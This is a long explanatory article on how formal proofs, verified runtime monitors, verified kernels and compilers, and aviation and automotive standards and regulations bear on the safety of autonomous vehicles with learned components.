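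Because the algorithm is simple, the researchers could work out which obstacles it is certain to detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector will then find a half-metre obstacle by the time it is 40 metres away. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. A 20-centimetre obstacle might not be detected until it is 10 metres away, which lowers the safe speed to 28 km/h. This gives regulators and engineers a clear choice between a lower speed limit, a better sensor and a larger minimum obstacle size.

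The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. It excludes a pedestrian crossing the road, like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The 2026 version also assumes that no sensor fails, so a broken laser could defeat the monitor too.

The separate monitor has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles that aren't in the car's way. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor in their 2026 system use the network's lane estimates. They simulated a parked obstacle that the network had failed to detect and tested each system ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time, and both versions of the monitor stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, no car crashed, but the car completed its route once with the original monitor and seven times with the monitor that could use lane estimates.

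Using a network's output in the monitor could bring back the original problem. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if the monitor uses information that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault could then affect both the monitor and the detector. They allow lane estimates on the grounds that lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results.

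The theorem covers only cases where the lane estimate is correct. In the experiment, a single network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detection from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unusual road could make both wrong at once. The monitor can still help then, but less. Suppose the lane error has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving directly and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, while the missed obstacle has an 80% chance of causing unsafe driving if nothing intervenes. In the paper's model, the probability of unsafe driving is then 90% without a monitor, 50% with the original monitor and 70% with the one that uses lane estimates.

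### Needless interventions and unsafe stops

A monitor that intervenes too often can make a car impractical. In the language-model experiments, the fallback was in control about a quarter of the time when traffic rules were included. In lighter traffic, the version that considered all possible behaviour covered 114 metres per run without traffic rules and 86 metres with them. Lin and colleagues explain that the simulator often started the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard to create a legal gap. The fallback might therefore be needed less often in ordinary traffic.

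Frequent false alarms also encourage engineers to weaken the monitor, as Uber did by adding a one-second delay before braking. Better predictions and more fallback options are safer because they reduce how often the monitor intervenes without giving up the guarantee.

Stopping is not always safe either. The original Perception Simplex can only bring the car to a full stop, which is dangerous in a motorway lane. Even a legally safe stop may lead to a crash if the driver behind is following too closely. A car that approaches a railway crossing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers the brakes 5 metres before the tracks, the car could stop on them, which is unsafe even though standing still there satisfies p ≤ S.

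The fallback must therefore end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. Lin and colleagues suggest that a fail-safe plan on a highway could end by handing over to a verified cruise control instead of stopping. Pek and colleagues' system can use the shoulder. At a railway crossing, the monitor would have to keep the car from entering unless there was room for it beyond the tracks.

### Monitoring the whole journey

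A car can avoid every collision and still fail to do its job, as in the pull-over example. Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* by giving a car faulty high-level commands that could make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its remaining fuel budget. They tested each monitor in 108 runs.

Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety left the success rate unchanged and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that also predicted the mission's progress raised the success rate to 73% and roughly halved the violations of restricted areas.

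Another monitor checked the mission's current state but made no predictions. It triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, compared with five times for the predictive monitor, yet the success rate stayed at 44%. Like a monitor that brakes too late, it often intervened after the mission was already in serious trouble.

The predictive monitor does not give a formal guarantee. It simulates one expected future instead of covering every possible one, and 27% of missions still failed.

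### Systems in production

Some companies describe similar designs. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end learned driving system with a separate classical safety system that adds redundancy and guardrails. A human driver must still supervise the car. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Waymo wrote that its foundation model generates trajectories and an onboard validation layer checks them. The description does not establish that this layer is purely rule-based.

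Neither company claimed in these announcements to have a formal proof that its checker, or the car as a whole, is safe. Mobileye comes closer because it builds its driving policy around RSS, but the proofs about RSS cover mathematical models of driving, not the software in Mobileye's products.

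## From the proved model to the code that runs

The proof about the car at the wall applies to a hybrid program, in which positions are exact real numbers and the controller may choose any acceleration that passes a test. A real car runs machine code, which the proof does not cover. Suppose a programmer copies the acceleration test but forgets the factor (A/B + 1), so that the extra term shrinks from 2.8 metres to 2.0. The theorem is still true, but a car travelling at 20 m/s with 42.1 metres left may now accelerate, and it then hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s.

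Platzer stresses that a safety proof about a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. The program must take only actions that the model's controller could take, and the world must behave as the model's equations allow. To get from the model to a running system, programmers write source code, a compiler translates it into machine code, an operating system controls when that code runs and which memory it can use, and a processor executes it. Engineers must either prove that each step works or trust it without proof.

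Refinement is one way to get from model to code. *Slow Down, Move Over* narrows the choices in its RSS model until the controller has a single action in each situation, and proves that this controller inherits the model's safety. Refinement is hard to do for a large network, and it doesn't show whether the road matches the model. A check during operation can help with both problems.

### Deriving the check from the proof

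Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to turn a proved model into a formula the vehicle can evaluate as it moves. Checking only the safety condition p ≤ S or the invariant isn't enough. A monitor for p ≤ S raises the alarm only after the car has hit the wall. A monitor for the invariant is also too late, because the fallback is proved safe only from states where the invariant still holds. It can also miss a faulty model. If a car is 200 metres from the wall and its brakes have lost half their force, the invariant calculated with the old B still holds.

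ModelPlex instead compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have moved from the first to the second. In differential dynamic logic, angle brackets mean "after at least one run". If x stands for the earlier values and x⁺ for the later ones, the condition is

⟨(controller; motion)\*⟩ (x = x⁺).

If the formula is true, the model can reach the new state, and the safety theorem covers every state the model can reach. But the formula contains a loop and differential equations, so a car can't evaluate it quickly. The prover therefore uses proof steps to transform it in advance into a plain arithmetic formula that implies it.

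Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, apply this to a small robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d. It can set its speed v instantly, up to a maximum V, and its controller runs at least every ε seconds. The check on the controller's new speed v⁺ is essentially

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

With V at 25 cm/s and ε at 0.22 seconds, the robot may keep driving if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away. Otherwise it must stop.

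A second check covers the motion. According to the model, the distance after t seconds is exactly d − vt, but a real sensor would almost never return that value. The safety proof needs only that t is at most ε and that the new distance is at least v(ε − t). After a tenth of a second at full speed, any reading of 3 centimetres or more passes. A reading of 2 centimetres fails; the obstacle may be moving towards the robot.

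If the controller's command fails its check, the fallback replaces it before it reaches the motors, and the proof still holds. If the vehicle's motion fails its check, the world no longer matches the model, so braking is no longer guaranteed to keep the vehicle safe. Mitsch and Platzer add a third check for this case. Before each command, it calculates whether any deviation up to a stated size could make the vehicle unsafe before the next measurement. This restores the guarantee, but only for deviations within that size, and no monitor can guarantee safety if the deviations have no limit.

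A simulation tested the first two checks on a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that ran every two seconds. After four seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The check on motion detected this at the next measurement, but a monitor that checked only the controller would have missed it. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

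The method also works on models of cars. KeYmaera X took about three seconds to derive a controller check from the two-car cruise control model that the highway proof builds on. The check has 78 arithmetic and logical operations, and an onboard computer can evaluate a formula of that size almost instantly.

All of these checks use measured values, so, like other monitors, they can't react to a pedestrian the perception system hasn't detected. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that can't measure their true state exactly, which helps when the size of the sensor error is known.

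### Carrying the proof down to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula, and in 2016 Mitsch and Platzer left open how to translate it into code with a proof. VeriPhy automates this step by generating a program, called a sandbox, from the proved model. The sandbox runs the untrusted controller, checks its commands, substitutes the fallback when necessary, and checks the next measurements. KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe.

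The sandbox still uses real numbers, which computers can't store exactly. VeriPhy replaces each one with a pair of 32-bit integers that bound it from below and above. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres and the threshold is 5.5, the result is unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot. Limited precision can therefore cause a needless stop but not an unsafe command. Bohrer and colleagues proved this in the prover Isabelle/HOL. Finally, CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

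The final theorem is that the robot is in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation of the model, doesn't run out of memory, and receives correct data from its sensors. The table lists what must still be trusted.

| Link | What is proved | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The robot never drives through the obstacle | The software that solves the algebra |
| Sandbox | Every run that passes the checks is safe | Accurate sensor readings |
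| Arithmetic | Results in integers agree with results in real numbers | The cores of two provers, about 12,000 lines, and some translation between them by hand |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the sandbox program does | The compiler's description of the processor |
| Operating system | Nothing | The untrusted controller can't alter the sandbox's memory |
| Drivers and hardware | Nothing | Sensors, motors and processor work as described |

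Using several provers adds software that engineers have to trust. To compensate, Bohrer and colleagues export each KeYmaera X proof and recheck it with a second program, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Rechecking the proof for the robot took 6.5 seconds.

In tests, the sandbox ran on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. One controller was correct. Another was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, so the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle itself approached, the check on motion detected the violation and the robot stopped before reaching it.

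The experiment shows that the generated code is fast enough and doesn't stop the robot too often. The robot's task is much easier than driving, because the robot halts within 2.5 centimetres and the model can treat stopping as instantaneous. The sensor is also a weak point, because it detects only about 94% of obstacles in typical indoor conditions, and its readings can be off by 3 centimetres, yet the code treats each reading as exact. A safety margin that the proofs don't cover allowed for this.

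*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that follows curved paths in the AirSim driving simulator, with several automatic controllers and a human driver. The proof covers a simple model of motion with a tolerance around the path, and the simulated vehicle usually stayed close enough to it for the monitor to be practical. The guarantee assumes that the supplied plan is free of collisions, so it covers following the path but not choosing it.

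### An operating system with a proof

VeriPhy relies on the operating system's kernel, the part with full access to the hardware, to keep the untrusted controller out of the sandbox's memory. If that separation fails, a bug in the controller could overwrite the measured distance or the monitor itself.

seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code always behaves as its specification requires. It follows that the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation, if the proof's assumptions hold. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. It left out 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 lines of assembly, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The researchers later removed the compiler from this list by proving that the executable file matches the C code. The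 project still runs tests, partly to examine code whose behaviour the proof assumes, as seL4's page on its proofs explains.

The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel. Much of the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The proof and its libraries came to about 200,000 lines. Donaldson (2026) counts about 165,000 lines for the proofs that connect the specification to the code, or 19 lines for each line of C.

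Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. When the developers added one new feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. At 12 person-years for 7,500 lines, a million lines of driving software would take 1,600 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, since a study cited by Donaldson suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. This is a strong practical reason to verify a small monitor and the kernel that protects it, and leave the planner unverified.

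### A compiler with a proof

A compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that if the source program has a defined meaning under the rules of C, the machine code does only what those rules allow. Of the roughly 42,000 lines in its development in the prover Coq, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated the work at about three person-years.

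Researchers have tested this claim with Csmith, which generates random C programs, compiles them with different compilers and compares the results. By early 2011, it had found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested. In about six years of processor time, it found no case where the version of CompCert then under development produced wrong code. Earlier versions did have errors, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. This is good evidence that the proof made a practical difference, and that the parts outside a proof are a sensible place to look for bugs.

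The same problem affects languages designed for verification. Dafny, for example, lets programmers prove properties of their source code and then compiles it. Donaldson and others have tested its compiler with random programs, because a compiler that produces wrong code invalidates the guarantee without any sign in the source code or the proof.

Verified components also have to fit together. A proof about a C program and a proof about a C compiler each rely on a mathematical definition of C. If the definitions differ, for example on what happens when a number overflows, both proofs can be correct while the combined system is wrong. The contracts between the components of a driving system have to match too.

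### A verified network after deployment

Neural networks have their own gap between the proved model and the code that runs, because a deployed network rounds after every operation and its result can depend on the order of the operations. Tools that assume exact arithmetic don't account for this. Suppose a unit in a network adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Near 100 million, the available numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect and the total is 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A graphics processor may use a different order from a desktop processor, so the same weights can give different outputs on the two machines.

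Real networks rarely contain such large weights, and the usual differences are tiny. Changing a braking command by a millionth of a metre per second squared wouldn't matter, but when two classes have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change the answer.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such cases can be found systematically. They ran a verification tool that is exact in theory on image classifiers and looked for pictures that only just passed the robustness check. They then searched the region around each picture and found altered versions that the running network misclassified, although the tool had reported that none existed. They also constructed a network whose rounding errors caused a second kind of tool, one based on bounds, to give wrong results.

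Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stronger property than they need, for example that the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than the possible rounding error. They then have to bound that error for the hardware and software in the car. Bounding the error of each operation, as VeriPhy does, would be more rigorous, but the bounds widen with every layer, and a large network has many operations.

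Preparing the input can cause larger errors than rounding does. Alberti and colleagues point out that software commonly rescales pictures before they reach the network, and that the standard format for verification queries doesn't record this step. If the software divides every colour value by 0.25, a change of 1/255 in the camera picture becomes 4/255 at the network's input. A proof of robustness to changes of 1/255 at the input then covers only a quarter of the intended range. Their platform, CAISAR, lets engineers include such steps in the specification.

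### Proofs written by AI systems

The figures for seL4 and CompCert date from when people wrote nearly every line of a proof. Language models can now write many of those lines. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove it correct. Models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an earlier kind of Dafny task, where the model is given the program and writes only the proof, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

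These percentages are not a fair comparison of the three languages, because the tasks differ. Most of the programs are also short, so the results don't show that a model could verify a kernel. But the results are probably out of date. Donaldson, who used Claude Opus 4.5, regards the leading models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. With AI assistance, he quickly completed a sizeable proof about random data generation in Lean, which he had never used before.

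His assessment is a personal account rather than a measurement, but he spent years on formal methods and largely left the field because they didn't scale. He now expects that projects that once took enormous effort may soon become mainstream. Models are also getting better at repairing proofs after the code changes, which could reduce work like the extra person-year for seL4. He is less hopeful about fully automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model can't reduce the number of states in a system. He also worries that fewer people will develop deep expertise if they ask a model for help whenever they get stuck.

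In 2026, Donaldson and colleagues began a project called Keystone to test these expectations on software that runs large language models for many users. Unlike driving software as a whole, this software has an unusually clear specification, because the next word's probabilities are a known function of the weights and the preceding text.

Engineers can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system, because the proof checker tests every inference against fixed rules. This checking is mechanical even when finding the proof took great ingenuity. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof, and only computing time is wasted. This holds only if the checker is sound and the model can't change the theorem or add assumptions to it.

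The checker cannot tell whether the theorem means what people intended. Suppose the wall theorem is correct in metres, but the programmer who connects the sensor supplies the distance in feet. The program reads 42.8 and allows the car to accelerate, although the wall is only 13 metres away. At 20 m/s, the car would hit the wall at more than 16 m/s even if it immediately braked at 5 m/s². The proof is still valid because its formula contains a number without a unit.

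An AI system can make such errors harder to notice. A person who struggles with a proof for weeks often discovers that the theorem is the wrong one, whereas a model may prove the wrong theorem in minutes. Donaldson therefore argues that reviewing specifications matters more than ever, and that engineers should also test them, including with randomly generated cases. For the wall controller, they could place a car at several distances from a real wall, measure each distance with a tape, and compare it with the number the program receives.

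## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A checked proof counts towards certification only if a regulator accepts it as evidence that a product meets a particular requirement. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules on when a proof can replace a test. Rules for cars mostly let manufacturers choose their evidence, and an authority then judges the argument as a whole.

### Proofs that replace tests in aircraft software

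The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Fisher and colleagues describe compliance with it as the primary way to get software approved in civil aviation. The standard has five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

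Many of these objectives concern the connection between requirements and code. Engineers write requirements, break them down until they are detailed enough to program from, and link each one to lines of code. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Code that no test reaches may serve no purpose, or a requirement may be missing.

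Suppose a monitor applies the brakes if the gap is too small or the last sensor reading is too old. At level C, tests must execute every statement, and one test with a small gap and a fresh reading does that. At level B, tests must also make the condition both true and false, so engineers add a test with a large gap and a fresh reading. Neither test uses an old reading, so a fault in the check for old readings could go unnoticed. At level A, engineers must also show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a third test with a large gap and an old reading.

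DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets a formal proof meet objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. Engineers must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. Because a proof doesn't run the code, they can't measure structural coverage. They must instead show that the proof covers each requirement in full, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the software on the A380.

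Rules like these always require some testing. Under them, a proof that the wall controller's code accelerates the car only when the distance check passes could replace the unit tests of that function. Engineers would still have to run the program on the car's own computer, because the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware.

### Why trained networks don't fit DO-178C

The program that runs a neural network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through all of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore reach 100% code coverage. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one, so coverage no longer helps to find errors.

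Engineers also can't trace requirements to code in a neural network, because nobody can match its weights to individual requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the same problem. Engineers can still set requirements for the network as a whole and test or verify it against them.

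The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) concludes that it can't yet prescribe a solution to these problems without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to limit the harm the component can do. A verified monitor with a fallback is one such design, and ASTM standard F3269 covers it. But adding a monitor doesn't automatically reduce the evidence needed for the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the EU's aviation regulator EASA won't lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

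### EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324

EASA asks for learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They test the network on independent data, estimate how well it will perform on inputs it has never seen, and check that its output stays stable under small disturbances. They must also show that the network behaves the same after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft, and keep records that link each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it.

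EASA distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that cooperates with them under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, and none at assurance levels A or B, which include systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

None of this was final in autumn 2026. EASA (2026) lists a second version of its guidance from March 2024 and a proposed third version from 3 June 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and it consulted on them until March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was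 moving towards requirements for specific domains.

The joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983, is also late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, after a first ballot at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026, and *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only networks that stop learning before deployment. It will not cover information security or human factors.

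The US regulator, the FAA, has started from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough. The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. It wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

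Robustness proofs could supply some of the evidence on sensitivity. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied this use in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) and concluded that the tools had to become more scalable. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. An applicant with a proof about a network must therefore still persuade the authority that the proof meets one of those objectives, a question that DO-333 has largely settled for conventional code.

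### Four standards for cars

Car manufacturers work with several overlapping standards, and none of the four main ones requires a formal proof.

| Standard | Subject | Main requirements | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Hazard analysis, safety levels, requirements traced through to tests | Recommended at the two highest levels |
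| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough, or from foreseeable misuse | A search for dangerous scenarios, and evidence that the remaining risk is low | Allowed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the component, management of its data, an assurance argument | Allowed |
| UL 4600 (2020, third edition 2023) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | A safety case, independent assessment, feedback from operation | Allowed |

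ISO 26262 rates each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Its tables of verification methods recommend formal verification at levels C and D and make no recommendation for or against it at A and B. Less rigorous semi-formal methods get a stronger recommendation at C and D, so a manufacturer can comply without using formal verification. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends formal methods at all but the lowest level, according to Fisher and colleagues.

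The other three standards cover problems that ISO 26262 does not fully address. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. No component had malfunctioned, so the hazard falls mainly under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must consider, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

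ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft international specification on verifying AI systems, covers formal methods in detail but treats them as a complement to testing, not a replacement. This is a more cautious position than that of DO-333. The caution is reasonable for neural networks, since even an exact proof about a network usually covers only a small region of inputs.

### The law on automated driving in 2026

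UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains one of the few legal driving rules that a prover could use almost unchanged. When a slower car cuts in at a steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and TTC is the time in seconds until the cars would collide. Multiplying both sides by v turns the rule into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v. This is how much the gap shrinks if the car waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. If the speed difference is 10 m/s, the system must avoid a crash whenever the gap is more than 11.8 metres.

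Legislators can't write a formula for every situation a driverless car might meet. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum WP.29 adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), after roughly ten years of work (the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to show, through a safety case and a safety management system, that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. According to the forum's session report, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

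The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Under its treaty, governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of 2026. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which governments may incorporate into their own law. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

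Regulation 2022/1426 has set EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for those made in small series. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its safety concept and run tests. The AI Act applies to vehicles mainly indirectly, because the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes vehicle rules. For AI in products that the Act covers directly, the high-risk rules now start on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial Drones Go To Work*. A revised EU product liability law will cover software in products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, so a manufacturer could be liable even if it had carefully proved its controller correct.

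In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government announced plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The US has no federal type approval for vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection rather than how well software drives. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports and can order recalls, while states such as California decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. A formal proof is therefore optional in all of these places, and helps most where an authority reviews a safety case.

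### A safety case for not hitting the car ahead

Suppose a network drives a car on a motorway and a verified monitor checks the car's following distance. The top claim of the safety case is that the car won't hit the vehicle ahead in the conditions it was designed for. The table divides this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the required gap prevents a collision if the assumptions hold | Proof | A situation the model leaves out, such as a car cutting in |
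| The monitor's code enforces the required gap | Proof, with tests on the car's computer | A hardware fault, or a distance in the wrong unit |
| The brakes respond within the assumed delay | Test | An overloaded computer |
| The car can always brake at the assumed rate | Test and field data | Ice or worn tyres |
| The car ahead won't brake harder than assumed | Field data and judgement | A crash further ahead |
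| The sensors detect the car ahead and measure the gap accurately enough | Test and field data | Glare, or an unusual trailer |
| The car recognises when conditions are unsuitable | Test | Sudden fog |
| The list of claims covers every important hazard | Judgement, with independent review | A hazard nobody thought of |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement by the authority | A poor estimate of the risk |

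Only two of the nine claims rest mainly on proof, but those two cover every combination of speeds and gaps, which is what tests cover worst. The other seven claims limit how safe the system can be. If the sensors lose the car ahead for a dangerously long time once in 10 million miles, a better proof can't reduce that rate, so the manufacturer should work on the sensors.

The claim that every hazard has been covered is the hardest to support. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification often assumes that the hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that they won't change during the system's life. None of these assumptions holds on public roads, which is a good reason for the UN rules to require monitoring after sale.

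### Requirements from human licences

Engineers can find some of the missing requirements by looking at what society already demands of people. Fisher and colleagues propose this for any task that people need a licence to perform. Engineers would examine four things:

- **What the licence tests.** They can assess physical skills in simulation. For knowledge, they need scenarios or proofs that show whether the software applies the rules, because a program could pass a written exam just by storing the answers.
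- **What examiners take for granted.** A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and can tell from an unfamiliar noise that something is wrong.
- **What the law requires, and when breaking it is justified.** A drone that is about to crash should leave its permitted area and come down on empty land if the alternative is to crash among people.
- **What the controls assume about their user.** A cockpit assumes human hands and human reaction times. Engineers can let the software use the existing controls, add an interface for it or replace the controls completely.

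Some requirements for humans don't apply to software. It doesn't need a test for impulsiveness, and an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't need to be able to land.

The British driving test relies on unstated assumptions about people. It begins with the candidate reading a number plate from 20 metres, and the examiner can assume that a person who sees well enough to do this will also recognise a child or a lorry. Engineers can't assume this about a camera and a neural network, so they need separate requirements for which objects the system must recognise, at what distances and in what light. The distances would also have to be longer than 20 metres, since a car can need 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

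The process is a good way to find requirements, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. A driving test can last 40 minutes because somebody who handles a few junctions well will probably handle similar ones. That inference is unsafe for neural networks, because even an accurate network can fail when a picture changes slightly.

### Proof compared with mileage

The 2016 estimate that a fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet must drive far enough without a death to bring this probability down to 5%:

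n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The injury rate is 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles for injuries.

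Fleets have since driven far enough to provide good evidence about injuries. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo did the study itself, and such comparisons depend on how they adjust for road types and unreported minor crashes, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

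The same miles are too few to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, and its fleet may have passed RAND's figure of 275 million by now. But that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the system stays the same throughout.

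Driving records and formal proofs complement each other. A driving record reflects glare, worn tyres and other drivers' strange behaviour, whether or not anyone modelled them. It can't support claims about snow if the fleet has driven only in warm cities, and a low crash rate can hide dangerous behaviour. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. Injury statistics would not have revealed the problem. Checking the software against a formal rule about school buses could have, if someone had written the rule and the car had recognised the bus.

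### After a software update

A manufacturer may change its driving software many times a year, and each change raises the question of which evidence still applies. Proofs about the other components remain valid if the changed one still meets its contract. The rest of the work depends on what changed:

- **A retrained planner.** The monitor's safety proof survives, but proofs about the planner's own network don't, because its weights are different.
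- **A retrained perception network.** The proof about following distance survives, but engineers must measure the network's errors again. A network that is better on average may be worse at night.
- **New braking limits in the monitor.** A proof that keeps these limits as symbols still holds. Engineers need new evidence that the brakes deliver what the formula assumes.
- **A new compiler or processor.** Proofs about the model survive, but proofs about the machine code may not, and a network's outputs may change slightly.
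- **New roads with the same software.** Every proof is still correct, but its assumptions may be false there.

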